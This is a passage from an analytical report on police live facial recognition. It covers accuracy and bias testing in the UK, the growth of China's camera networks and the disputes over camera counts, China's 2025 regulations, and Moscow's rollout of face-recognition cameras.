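The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials in the same period, also with NEC software. Its cameras produced 96 alerts at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival from a watchlist of only 528. The force then adopted the newer algorithm and, in early 2019, better cameras. Its watchlists also grew, from 306 and 489 names at two 2018 trials in Stratford to around 2,000 or more in Soho and Romford.

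Two academics watched the last six trials from the control rooms. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, followed each of 42 alerts to its end:

- Officers dismissed 16 as not credible.
- They tried to stop people in the other 26 cases and lost four in the crowd.
- They checked the identity of 22 people. Fourteen were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

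None of the Stratford alerts led to a confirmed match. Soho produced two and Romford six, too few to show whether the better cameras helped.

Human review, which police present as the safeguard, also did badly here. Officers looked at both pictures before every stop, and they were wrong in 14 of 22 cases. Fussey and Murray noticed a presumption in favour of intervening. Some watchlist entries were out of date, so the cameras flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with.

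*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019), a trade-press report, described the system as "81 per cent inaccurate" based on the result, and the force attacked the findings. The researchers had shown only that eight alerts were verifiably correct. Nobody checked the 16 people whom officers dismissed, so some of those alerts may also have been correct.

### The 2022 test and its re-run

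The two forces then commissioned the kind of test that the trials had lacked, which the National Physical Laboratory ran with volunteers in London and Cardiff in 2022. The Corsight evaluation later reused the video. Most of the volunteers came from agencies for film extras. Each scanned a badge after every pass, which gave Mansfield about 4,000 records of who had walked by and when.

At its default threshold of 0.60, NEC's software recognised the volunteers in 89% of passes. Scaled to a watchlist of 10,000, its false alarm rate was about one in 6,000. Mansfield compares this with earlier versions of the software, which found 72% of people and raised a false alarm for one passer-by in 1,000 on watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000, roughly the sizes in the Soho and Romford trials. Adjusted for watchlist size, the false alarm rate had fallen about twentyfold.

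| Test | Watchlist | People found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff final, June 2017 (NEC) | 1,200 | unknown | about 1 in 74 arrivals |
| Earlier NEC versions, four deployments | 2,000 to 4,000 | 72% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Five deployments, summer 2022 (NEC) | 10,000 | 89% | 1 in 6,000 |
| Same 2022 video, re-run for 2026 report (Corsight) | 18,000 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 |

The volunteers also had still photographs taken, including phone selfies in whatever pose they liked. The same software searched the custody pictures used for the live test and ranked the right person first for every one of roughly 4,000 stills. The gap between that 100% and the live test's 89% is as close as anyone has come to measuring how much street conditions reduce accuracy, although live recognition also has to apply a threshold, which the still searches did not.

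Site conditions affected the results as much as the choice of person did. The hit rate was 91% when the street was quiet and 85% when it was busy. On the most crowded day the system found 77% of people shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller people, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter ones. In Cardiff the heat broke the cameras, and the hurriedly installed replacement captured faces that were smaller and turned further to the side. Recognition dropped until the laboratory adjusted the detection settings.

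Face recognition will do worse with real watchlists than it did in the test, because people age after their photos are taken. The laboratory photographed its volunteers on the day they walked past the cameras. The weather was also sunny throughout the test.

The re-run with Corsight's software suggests that progress in the street has slowed. Corsight's product would find about 90% or 91% of people at the false alarm rate where NEC's found 89%, based on interpolation between the thresholds that the National Physical Laboratory published. The comparison covers only two suppliers, and neither product is necessarily the best available. Still, the lowest miss rate on mugshots was falling quickly in those years, and this comparison shows no similar improvement.

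### Whose faces produce the errors

Missed matches showed no consistent pattern by ethnicity. NEC's software recognised Black women least often, at 83% against 90% for everyone else, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Corsight's recognised Black men most often (94%) and white men least often (86%), also not a significant difference. Age mattered more. NEC's software recognised 84% of people under 21 and 93% of those over 42, although most of the youngest volunteers were police cadets who came on the busiest day, and many were short.

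False alarms fell disproportionately on Black volunteers. When Mansfield lowered NEC's threshold to 0.56, the system wrongly matched 33 volunteers. Twenty-two were Black and three were white, although Black volunteers made 29% of the passes and white volunteers 45%. Corsight's software had the same weakness. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, its estimated false alarm rate was about one in 375 for Black women and one in 1,900 overall, and the test produced no false alarms for white volunteers.

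At the stricter settings that the laboratory recommends, false alarms are so rare that the laboratory found no significant difference between groups and judged both systems equitable. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* stresses that the differences are not significant at some settings. Big Brother Watch (2023) replied that the software is biased and that the police merely have the option of hiding the bias.

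The laboratory's own estimates support some of the criticism. At the default threshold, with a list of 10,000 people with the same make-up as the Met's arrests, Mansfield estimated a false alarm rate of between one in 4,300 and one in 4,700 for Black men, Black women and Asian men, and below one in 10,000 for white people and Asian women. These estimates are based on a handful of volunteers. The rates are all low, so the practical harm depends on how many people a force scans.

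By 2025 the Met was scanning millions of faces. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the force's 2025 review were Black. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The second claim is hard to accept without knowing the racial makeup of the people scanned. By a simple calculation, if about half of them were Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about one time in twenty, and less often if the share were smaller. Some sites may have had crowds that were half Black, but London's population as a whole is not.

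Retrospective search raised the same concern on a larger scale. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Cognitec software behind the national tool for searching the Police National Database. In its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office acknowledged bias, said it was confident that training and procedure protected the public from it, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. DIGIT reported that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

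### Wrongful stops and arrests

A wrong alert from a live camera usually leads to a stop. Shaun Thompson, whom the Met's cameras mistook for a man on the watchlist, showed officers several identity documents. They still held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, according to South West Londoner. The Met says none of its false alerts in the year it reviewed led to an arrest. South Wales Police made the same claim about its first deployments in a statement that Statewatch (2018) published.

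The best-known wrongful arrests happened in the United States and came from retrospective search. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches, after software matched a poor frame from a shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and the city settled his lawsuit in 2024. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Williams and Woodruff are both Black. In each case a witness picked the suspect from a set of photographs after the software had listed them as a possible match.

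Even a good algorithm can lead to a false identification. A search without a similarity threshold returns candidates even if the person in the picture is not in the database, and then every candidate is a lookalike. A better algorithm finds closer lookalikes, which a witness is more likely to mistake for the person they saw. A low error rate on a benchmark therefore gives little protection unless detectives find independent evidence.

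### The dispute over the false alarm figures

Police and campaigners divide false alerts by different totals. Big Brother Watch's 2018 figure of 98% was a share of all alerts, as Fussey and Murray explain, while the Met's 0.0003% is a share of all faces scanned. The share of alerts matters to someone an officer has just stopped, and the share of faces to someone deciding whether to walk down the street.

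The police case for live facial recognition has become much stronger since the trials. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* (2026) reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year. The share of alerts that are wrong, which a critic might prefer as a measure, has also fallen sharply since 2020.

The Met's false alert rate of about one in 250,000 is some forty times lower than the laboratory's one in 6,000, most likely because the Met used a stricter threshold. Neither rate includes the people the system missed. In the 2022 test, NEC's software raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.64, but it found only 79% of the volunteers. A force can therefore improve its published totals by setting a stricter threshold, even if the system then misses one wanted person in five. The totals also depend on how the force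 classifies alerts it never resolves, such as those where officers lose the person in a crowd.

There is still little independent evidence. The two laboratory results for live recognition are based on the same five days of video. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge welcomed the first result as a substantial improvement in accuracy but asked for more work on fairness and accountability. NIST took eight years to follow up its own video test. It drafted the rules for a new test in January 2024, and says the new test covers crowded places, steep camera angles and faces more than 300 metres away. Since 2022 the public has had to rely mainly on police forces' own counts.

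### How many years

A reasonable standard for street use is that a system with a watchlist of thousands finds about nine in ten of the wanted people who pass and raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 passers-by. NEC's software demonstrably met this standard in July and August 2022, a little over eight years after programs matched human scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild and under four years after NIST's large mugshot test.

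Eight years is an upper limit on the lag, because nobody ran a comparable test between the London trials and 2022. Software from the trial years had only just reached one false alarm in 1,000 and still missed more than a quarter of the people it should have found. Later software therefore probably met the standard between 2019 and 2022, five to eight years after the benchmark. The lag was shorter at controlled sites. At NIST's passenger gate, with a few hundred people in the database, algorithms from December 2015 missed only 6%, less than two years after the benchmark.

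London's Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition on a crowd in August 2016, six years before the test that showed it could work.

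## How fast did China build a nationwide system?

China began building a nationwide camera network in 2003, more than a decade before software could reliably recognise a passer-by. Its local governments added face recognition on a large scale in the second half of the 2010s. By 2019, authorities in a third of China's counties were buying surveillance equipment in a single year, and hundreds of the contracts awarded each year mentioned faces. Police in London and Cardiff were then still running trials in which most alerts were wrong. It is much harder to establish how well the Chinese systems worked, or how often anyone used them.

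### Cameras before deep learning

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, started the Golden Shield Project in 2003. Outside China the project is best known for internet censorship, but the ministry also used it to build databases covering 96% of citizens, according to CSET, a Georgetown research centre. One of them, the National Basic Population Information Database, combines household registration with travel and criminal records. Adults also carry identity cards with photographs, so the state had a name and a reference picture for nearly everyone before it had software that could match them to faces in camera footage.

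China launched a series of surveillance programmes, starting with Safe Cities in 2003, Skynet in 2005 and Smart Cities in 2012, according to *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* from ChinaFile, the Asia Society's online magazine. Skynet was meant to provide round-the-clock video of main streets, schools and business districts from 20 million cameras in 16 provinces and cities. City governments also made property operators install cameras. In December 2006, Beijing's municipal government ordered hotels, shopping centres, hospitals, schools, housing compounds and car parks to install video systems, and the Guangzhou government issued similar rules in 2007.

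These programmes covered cities. The model for the countryside came from Pingyi, a county in Shandong province with a million people and about 300 police officers. From 2013 the county government installed more than 28,500 cameras, with at least six in even the smallest villages. Residents got television boxes that let them watch live footage and press a button to call the police, which one resident did to report a collapsed manhole cover. The cameras also ran face recognition software, but the county relied on residents to do much of the watching.

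### Sharp Eyes and the 2020 deadline

In April 2015 the Communist Party and the government issued a joint opinion, *Strengthening the Construction of a Societal Security Prevention and Control System*. A month later, nine Party and state agencies followed with a policy on cameras. It called for video surveillance to cover key public areas such as roads by 2020 and for the authorities to share the footage, according to China Daily's *China to fully cover key public areas with video surveillance by 2020* (2015).

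The agencies gave crime, traffic and "social management" as their reasons. Shine's *China to install video cameras in key public areas* reported the plan alongside steps to prevent extremist attacks. ChinaFile found that many official documents repeat a warning about people who "cross jurisdictions to band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". Economists have since tested whether local unrest drove purchases.

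Sharp Eyes took its name from a saying of Mao's about neighbours who watch one another. The project extended the cameras to rural areas and was meant to connect the systems that earlier campaigns had left separate. The policy set a target of linking 100% of cameras in key public areas to a common network.

The goal announced in 2015 covered video but set no target for face recognition. By 2018, the official newspaper Legal Daily had reported that the national five-year plan required 100% coverage by surveillance and face recognition, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Aims For Near-Total Surveillance, Including in People's Homes*. Officials in Sichuan province announced that they had finished installing more than 40,000 Sharp Eyes cameras in over 14,000 villages, or fewer than three per village, according to the same article.

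The agencies also left "coverage" loosely defined. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes how officials in Shishan, a town in Guangdong province, wanted "30 percent coverage" and took this to mean 30 cameras per square kilometre, or about 9,900 in all. By that measure, full coverage would be 100 cameras per square kilometre, and Chicago, with 50 government cameras per square kilometre in 2018, was half covered. A mandatory national standard on filming in key areas, *Specifications for Video and Image Information Collection in Public Security Key Areas* (2018), took effect only in January 2020, the last year of the programme.

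### Procurement notices as a diffusion curve

The best record of how surveillance purchases spread is ChinaFile's collection of about 76,000 notices from the government's procurement website, dated June 2004 to May 2020. Chinese authorities publish these notices so that companies can bid. About 22,000 of them are awards, which name the winning company, and more than 8,500 agencies appear as buyers.

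Only one award in 2009 contained the phrase "human face", compared with about 350 in 2018 and 470 in 2019. From 2010 to 2019, the number of surveillance notices of all kinds grew almost twentyfold, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*. Face recognition therefore spread much faster than the overall surveillance market, though it started from almost nothing.

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few buyers are left. The curve was probably still in its steep part in 2019, when the number of awards rose by 120, about three times the average yearly increase since 2009. That was growth of 34%, whereas awards had doubled about every 13 months on average between 2009 and 2018, from one to 350. The comparison means little because the earlier rate is calculated from a single contract. ChinaFile calls 2018 and 2019 the high-water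 mark for surveillance purchases, but its records stop in May 2020, too early to show whether buying then fell.

The notices also give a rough ceiling on how widely face recognition had spread. The 998 counties that bought any surveillance equipment in 2019 were a third of the total, so China has about 3,000 counties. If each of that year's 470 face recognition awards came from a different county, they would cover 16% of counties. The true reach could be wider, because cities and provinces also buy systems that serve many counties and the archive is incomplete, or narrower, because some buyers appear more than once. The awards come from nearly every part of the country, but they do not show that most of China had face recognition by the end of 2019.

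Counting notices also gives a contract for five cameras the same weight as one for five thousand, and looking at spending helps correct for this. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* counts 14.3 billion renminbi (about US$2.1 billion) in purchases that mentioned Sharp Eyes and 8.6 billion in purchases of face recognition, some of which also mentioned Sharp Eyes. The central government contributed 3.1 billion renminbi (about US$463 million) to Sharp Eyes from 2015 to the end of 2017. Local governments had to fund most of the rest.

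The Sharp Eyes total is only about 10 renminbi (US$1.50) per person in China over five years. ChinaFile warns that its totals are almost certainly too low, partly because some projects used private partners and listed a government budget of zero.

A widely repeated comparison of surveillance and education spending in Zhoukou, a city of 11 million in Henan province, is probably misleading. Party and government offices there spent 270 million renminbi on surveillance in 2018, nearly as much as the education budget. That budget would be about 25 renminbi per resident, while the education commission of Fengtai, a district of Beijing, spent about 3,000 per resident. The Zhoukou figure is more likely the education bureau's own budget than the cost of the city's schools.

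### Xiqiao's 300 face cameras

In Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong province, the local government added face recognition to an existing camera network. Between 2006 and 2018, officials commissioned more than 1,100 ordinary cameras. In 2019 they sought 300 more that were compatible with face recognition, along with poles, lights and fibre-optic cables, for what they called a "portrait perception network".

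The planners chose camera locations by listing the reasons people leave home. They started with the basic needs of food, clothing, housing and transport, then added healthcare, finance, culture, entertainment and travel. They planned to put cameras at the entrances of grocery shops, restaurants, bus stations, kindergartens, cinemas and a martial arts gym. ChinaFile calculated that a tourist climbing the local mountain would pass at least ten places where a camera could record her face.

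The planners also sorted places by how easily a camera could get a clear picture. "Core" points were those where people line up, such as security checks. "Key" points had wide passages and irregular crowds, as in hospitals and shopping malls. Pavements and scenic areas were only "auxiliary". This ranking matches the results of NIST's video test.

Other places bought far fewer cameras made for face recognition.

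| Place | Cameras | Of which for face recognition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiqiao, Guangdong (all purchases, 2006 to 2019) | about 1,400 | 300 | 21% |
| Chongxin county, Gansu (2019 plan) | nearly 400 | 5 | just over 1% |
| Shawan county, Xinjiang (2017 plan) | 4,791 | 70 | 1.5% |

In Chongxin, three of the five were for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists. These figures contradict the news site Mind Matters (2022), which claimed in its summary of a New York Times study of bidding documents that almost all Chinese cameras have face recognition software. But the table probably understates what was technically possible, because the police can run face recognition on pictures from any camera with enough resolution.

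Mind Matters also reports that a tender for a face database in Fujian province put the load at 2,000 stored face images per camera per day. At that rate, Xiqiao's 300 cameras would collect 600,000 images a day, two for every resident. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, staff would have to dismiss 600 false alerts a day. Even at the rate of one in 6,000 that NEC's software achieved in Britain in 2022, they would have to dismiss 100. The number of alerts also depends on a town's watchlists, and some buyers wanted many lists. In Hangzhou, the Party's law-enforcement committee in Xiaoshan district bought a system that can hold 999 separate lists, each with its own alarm threshold.

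### Xinjiang

The government built fastest in Xinjiang, the north-western region where it has interned Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities on a massive scale. Shawan, a county there, has just over 200,000 people, most of them from China's Han majority. In 2017 it had 484 cameras feeding several separate systems. A feasibility study that year proposed 4,791 networked high-definition cameras. Seventy of them would be face recognition units, including 50 for mosques.

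The planned cost was 105.1 million renminbi, about 500 per resident. That is about 50 times the national average per person for Sharp Eyes over five years. ChinaFile's national total is too low, but it would have to be off by a very large factor to explain the difference. The county's notice listed a budget of zero because a public-private partnership was to pay.

Shawan's plan used much the same technology as plans elsewhere in China and cited much the same national programmes. But police in Xinjiang watched whole ethnic and religious groups, while police elsewhere mostly looked for people on lists, such as fugitives, former prisoners, drug users and petitioners. Xinjiang's police also used more staff and barriers, with checkpoints and small police posts throughout the region. People in Shawan had to give an identity number and have their picture taken to enter places such as hotels and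 internet cafes.

The checkpoints probably explain much of the speed. When someone hands over an identity number and stands for a photograph, the software only has to compare that photograph with the one on file. Authorities who can make everybody do this don't have to wait for software that recognises people in a moving crowd. The police can also use the new pictures to improve later searches, as Shawan's planners hoped.

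Evidence of daily use is much stronger in Xinjiang than in the rest of China, because residents, researchers and foreign governments have described the checkpoints. The UN human rights office found in 2022 that surveillance there was "highly invasive" and "likely to be discriminatory", according to IPVM's *Hikvision Pelco cameras pictured in CBS feature on Xinjiang*. Procurement notices are a poor guide to the region, since ChinaFile found only a few and suspects that officials removed others or never posted them.

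Some of the methods appeared elsewhere. Notices from Beijing and from Guangxi, in the south, called for software to identify Uyghurs, and railway police and officials in Gansu and Chongqing wanted software to determine ethnicity. CSET reports that Huawei and Megvii, an early seller of face recognition to police, worked together in 2018 on a system for detecting Uyghurs. None of this shows that the software was accurate.

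### Did the police use what they bought?

There is little evidence of how police used live facial recognition outside Xinjiang. South China Morning Post's *China the most surveilled nation?* mentions that police caught three fugitives at pop concerts within two months in 2018. Concertgoers file through gates where a camera can see each face. These arrests show that some police forces used live recognition, but not how often the systems failed, since the police had reason to publicise only the arrests.

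The case of Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights lawyer, shows how little outsiders can establish about the role of surveillance technology in an arrest. Xu hid from the police for nearly two months before officers found him in February 2020. He had stopped using a mobile phone but sometimes went out to exercise and eat. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile that proving surveillance technology had led to a particular arrest was "like trying to find a needle in the sea".

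State media made far larger claims, reporting that Skynet could scan the whole Chinese population in one second with 99.8% accuracy, according to CSET. The accuracy figure can't be assessed without a false alarm rate. At a strict threshold, which limits false alarms, the best algorithms in NIST's 2018 test missed more than 10% of people even on mugshots, in a database less than a hundredth the size of China's population. CSET researcher Dahlia Peterson writes that the claim ignores "glaring technical limitations".

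The networks were also poorly connected. Local governments bought their systems separately, and in 2020 no single database held all the country's surveillance data, so the police could lose someone who crossed a county line. Connecting cameras took a lot of clerical work. Nanjing's video office (2018) issued technical guidelines on how agencies should number, label and register each camera so that a city-wide network could find it. Officials sought to complete a platform in Beijing in 2019 that would handle 200,000 cameras from different departments, with room for up to a million.

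In a rare official audit of Sharp Eyes, the police in Wuhai, a city in Inner Mongolia, reported that 85% of cameras were connected and that they had brought more than 7,000 video feeds from key areas and industries onto one platform (Wuhai police, 2020). Wuhai is small and mostly urban, which made the job easier, but it still fell short of 100% in 2020, the program's final year. The 85% figure may be generous because the police were assessing their own work.

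According to CSET's account from about that time, public reports suggested China had come very close to its coverage goal but did not establish that it had succeeded. Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute cautioned against treating the patchwork as chaos, since these projects run for decades and improve in small steps. Her view fits Wuhai, where an incomplete network still gave the police thousands of feeds in one place.

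Later records show that the work continued well past 2020. In 2025 Anting, a town on the edge of Shanghai, invited bids for a networked camera service through the Jiading district procurement centre. In a 2026 tender, the police of Changning, a central district of Shanghai, wrote that their new video platform could connect only to cameras the police had built, not to those run by businesses and other organisations, and that it shared too little with the rest of the government. They wanted equipment to fix both problems, including a link to the district's Sharp Eyes platform. Older systems may have provided some of these connections. Still, a police force in one of China's richest cities was paying for links that the 2015 policy had set as a goal for 2020.

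The Standardization Administration of China was still working on how to connect the cameras in 2025. Its *Technical requirements for video and image information sharing and exchanging network* (2025) took effect on 1 May 2026, as did *Video and image analysis system for public security* (2025), which covers the software that analyses the pictures. China was quicker to specify face recognition software. *GB/T 31488-2015* (2015), its national standard for face recognition in surveillance video, came out in the year Google published FaceNet.

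### Where the 700 million cameras came from

Many articles measure China's system by its number of cameras, most often citing 700 million, but nobody has published a count that supports that figure.

The most careful estimates came from IHS Markit, a market research firm that has tracked camera shipments since 2004, according to the abstract of its *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report 2019* (2019). The firm estimated how many of the cameras sold were in use, including those in shops and offices. Its totals for China appear in a trade-press article, *Both China and U.S. see rise in video surveillance cameras*, and in the South China Morning Post. Security Today's *One Billion Surveillance Cameras Expected to Be Installed Globally By 2021* (2019) gives the firm's worldwide estimate of 770 million cameras, 54% of them in China. A rival firm, IDC, expected 2.76 billion in China alone by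 2022 (Song, *IDC predicts China to have 2.76 billion surveillance cameras by 2022*), or about two for every resident.

| Year | Cameras in China | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 210 million | shipment-based estimate |
| 2017 | 170 million | estimate by the same firm |
| 2018 | 349 million | shipment-based estimate |
| 2019 | about 416 million | 54% of the world estimate |
| 2021 | 567 million | forecast made in 2019 |
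| 2022 | 2.76 billion | IDC forecast |
| 2023 onwards | "over 700 million" | repeated without a count |

The 2017 figure is lower than the 2015 one, so IHS Markit must have changed its method or definition between reports. The figures can show rapid growth, but not an exact total for any year.

*Big Brother is watching* (Sharma, March 2023) stated, without giving a source, that China had over 700 million cameras. It also presented IHS Markit's forecast of 567 million for 2021 as a count. The 700 million figure may come from extrapolating IHS Markit's figures for 2018 and 2021, which imply growth of about 18% a year and would give roughly 670 million in 2022 and 780 million in 2023.

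Comparitech, a consumer technology site, then made the estimate look more precise than it was. It took IHS Markit's world total of about one billion cameras and attributed 700 million of them to China, a 70% share that is well above IHS Markit's own figure. Dividing by China's population gave 494 cameras per 1,000 people. Comparitech multiplied this ratio by the population of each Chinese city to get 15,065,778 cameras in Shanghai and 11,168,320 in Beijing. It says it did this because the older city figures varied so widely. An earlier edition had put Taiyuan, a northern city, at about 117 per 1,000, according to ASIS International's *The Rise of the Surveillance State*.

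The calculated city figures then circulated on social media as data. Chinascope's *China's Surveillance State* reports them from an account on X, with Shanghai at 15.06 million and Beijing at 11.16 million, next to the national estimate of over 700 million. Comparitech had derived the city totals from the national estimate, so they do not confirm it, though a reader could easily think they do. The German broadcaster DW repeated the national figure in Laszczak's *Is China's facial recognition data for sale?* (June 2025).

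Local records suggest that the government controls far fewer cameras than Comparitech estimates for China. Xiqiao bought about 5 cameras per 1,000 residents over 13 years, a hundredth of Comparitech's ratio. The Beijing platform was designed for 200,000 cameras, less than 2% of the 11 million that Comparitech estimates for the city. Private cameras account for part of the difference. Government spending made up 47.6% of China's video surveillance sales in 2018, according to IDC figures in the South China Morning Post.

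Sources also use the name Skynet inconsistently, which makes their camera counts harder to compare. ChinaFile reports 20 million cameras in the original project, while Chinascope summarised a 2022 Voice of America report that put more than 200 million under the police's Skynet system. Comparitech assigns all 700 million to Skynet.

Totals like these are also a poor measure of state surveillance. In 2018 IHS Markit estimated one camera for every 4.1 people in China and one for every 4.6 in the United States. The two countries differ more in police access to the video. Chinese police have been buying platforms that collect live video from hotels, schools, petrol stations and shops, whereas American police mostly ask private owners for recordings after a crime.

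### The 2025 rules and the police

Regulation came long after the cameras were installed. The Ministry of Public Security published a first draft law on public video surveillance in 2016, according to Sixth Tone's *China unveils first draft law on public video surveillance*, and the final regulations took effect in 2025. In the meantime, the main national provision was Article 26 of the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, reproduced in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*. The article allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them, with clear signs, and bars other uses of the images without consent.

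Public concern had grown by then, much of it about businesses. A Beijing research centre ran an opt-in online survey in 2019. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that face recognition had made places such as shopping areas and public transport safer, but 80% worried about careless handling of the data. Fortune (2020) reported that local opposition was prompting legislation that might bring new privacy standards.

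The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), which came into force on 1 April 2025. They ban cameras in hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets and changing rooms, with fines of up to 20,000 yuan (about US$2,760). Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days and record who looks at it and why. The regulations define a video system as one that collects, transmits, displays and stores images, so they barely cover the software that recognises people in those images.

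Article 20 allows state bodies to retrieve footage for law enforcement and emergencies if they follow the procedures in other laws and take no more than their duties require. The police supervise and inspect these systems and discipline their own officers for misuse. Anyone may report a violation, but the regulations create no independent body to investigate the police.

The regulations also require operators of the public systems they list to register the location, number and type of their cameras with the local police. The Beijing police told operators of existing systems to register by 1 July 2025, on a website run for the ministry. If the ministry ever publishes a total from this register, it will be a much better guide than the 700 million figure.

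In 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* jointly with the Ministry of Public Security. The rules took effect on 1 June 2025. They require organisations to tell people what they do with face data, offer another way to prove identity where one exists, and file details with the regulator once they hold the face data of 100,000 people. The rules exempt research and algorithm training.

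The measures do not exempt the police by name, but the duties to inform people, keep face data on the device and limit how long it is stored do not apply where another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. Equipment in public places must be "necessary to maintain public security", which is the reason the police would give for installing it. The measures also encourage organisations to check identities against official sources such as the national population database, which the Ministry of Public Security built under Golden Shield.

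The August 2023 draft prohibited using face recognition to analyse ethnicity or religion, although the rules had exceptions for some bodies, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Firms using facial recognition in China face new rules* (2023). The final text has no such prohibition. Neither set of rules requires a warrant for a face search, limits whom the police may put on a watchlist, sets a maximum error rate or makes any police force publish how many faces it scans.

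## How fast did Moscow, and then the rest of Russia, adopt it?

Moscow went from about 3,000 cameras with live face recognition in September 2017 to 105,000 in January 2020. Almost all of the growth came in the last nine months of that period, because the city already had the cameras and the network and mainly needed servers and software. The rest of Russia followed more slowly. By 2023 a supplier claimed that face recognition was in use in 60 regions, but few cameras outside the capital seem to recognise faces even now.

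Moscow's rollout is easier to date than China's because one city agency, the Department of Information Technologies, runs the video network, and journalists have followed its contracts closely.

### From 3,000 cameras to 105,000

Since 2012, Moscow has kept its camera recordings for five days, and by 2017 it was storing about 20 million hours of video at a time. In a Bloomberg report carried by the Star Tribune, Artem Ermolaev, who ran the department, said police officers could not process that much on their own. The city tested software from NtechLab, the Moscow start-up behind FindFace, on 1,500 cameras. The Bell's *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology* reports that the city first used these cameras on 12 June 2017, at a protest led by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

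That September the city announced the system's launch, with more than 3,000 cameras connected. *Moscow has one of the world's largest CCTV systems with face recognition*, on the city's English-language website, mos.ru, put the number at over 160,000, which was the size of the whole network. Ermolaev contradicted this, saying the city would use recognition only in the districts that most needed it, because using it on every camera would triple a yearly bill of 5 billion roubles (US$86 million).

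Moscow ran a large trial of facial recognition around the 2018 football World Cup. In April the metro installed cameras at stations near the venues, and by May it had loaded about 50,000 photographs of wanted people, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Arrests 42 Suspects Using New Facial Recognition Technology in Metro Stations* (2018). Police officers received smartphone alerts when a face matched. About 500 cameras across several host cities ran NtechLab's software.

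The city then expanded the system very little for almost a year. In April 2019 Eduard Lysenko, its IT minister, said it had 1,500 recognition cameras, fewer than it had announced in 2017. He promised 105,000 by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow's CCTV network to deploy facial recognition to 70 times more cameras*. The city met that target almost exactly.

| Date | Cameras with recognition | Cameras in the network | Who gave the recognition figure |
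|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | over 3,000 | 160,000 | city IT department |
| April 2019 | 1,500 | 167,000 | city IT minister |
| January 2020 | 105,000 | 175,000 | city video surveillance chief |
| September 2020 | "all" | about 175,000 | European Court of Human Rights |
| September 2021 | 125,000 | not given | Moscow government |
| September 2026 | 150,000, some in other regions | 650,000, of which 190,000 in other regions | mayor |

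By January 2020 about 60% of Moscow's cameras had facial recognition, enough to count as city scale if the police used them routinely. The September 2020 figure comes from the background section of the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) and is probably too high, since the city's own later figures are lower. The date may instead refer to the metro's new video system, which began working at all stations on 1 September, according to ICT.Moscow's *Metro video surveillance system will monitor the crowdedness of metro cars* (2020).

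### Why the last step took months

Moscow's cameras already sent their video to a central data centre, and the recognition software runs on those streams. The city therefore needs more computing power and a software licence to add an existing camera to the recognition system, but it doesn't have to send anyone to the camera.

Most of the money went to servers and other equipment. Marrow's *Moscow court case challenges city's facial recognition use after launch* (2020), a Reuters report, found at least 3.3 billion roubles (US$53.3 million) of hardware spending over about a year in state purchase records. In November 2019 the public Wi-Fi company Maxima Telecom won a 1.15 billion rouble contract for the servers. In December NtechLab won the software contract, worth 200 million roubles (about US$3.2 million). The system was fully operational on 1 January 2020.

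That is about US$30 per camera for software and US$500 for hardware, across 105,000 cameras. The software bill was probably somewhat higher, because the city also bought temporary licences from two other Russian companies, VisionLabs and Tevian. By 2022 four algorithms were analysing each video stream at the same time, and a formula combined their results, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022).

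The cost had fallen a good deal since Ermolaev's estimate, which implied an extra 10 billion roubles a year for 170,000 cameras, though the two sums are not strictly comparable because his covered running costs. The city had cameras and working software in 2017 and held back mainly because of the price of computing.

The location of the cameras also helped. In September 2019 most of them pointed at apartment building entrances or down from rooftops, according to *Moscow Plans Face-ID Camera Network for Opposition Protests* (Khrennikov, 2019). A camera at a front door captures one face at a time from close up, much like the passenger gate where algorithms did best in NIST's video test. Rooftop cameras could not identify anyone in a crowd.

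After the summer's large protests over a city election, Moscow hired the company Sitronics for 260 million roubles to help design a system that could monitor mass gatherings in real time. Lysenko had announced the main expansion three months before the protests began, so they do not explain it.

### What officials say it achieved

Officials' arrest totals often conflict. For the 2017 trial, Ermolaev said six people were detained in two months, while the city claimed on its website that there were over 50 arrests during the pilot. For the World Cup, the head of Rostec, a state corporation that bought a stake in NtechLab in 2018, claimed about 180 detentions. Lysenko's list added up to 80 people, 60 of them fans banned from matches.

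Sergei Sobyanin, Moscow's mayor, has made the largest claims. In August 2026, while he headed the ruling party's election list, he said that Sfera, the video system used at major transport sites, had led to the arrest of more than 30,000 people on the federal wanted list in the past year, according to the state news site Vesti (2026). In September he said the cameras had found more than 30,000 wanted people, but gave no period (Moskva City News Agency, 2026).

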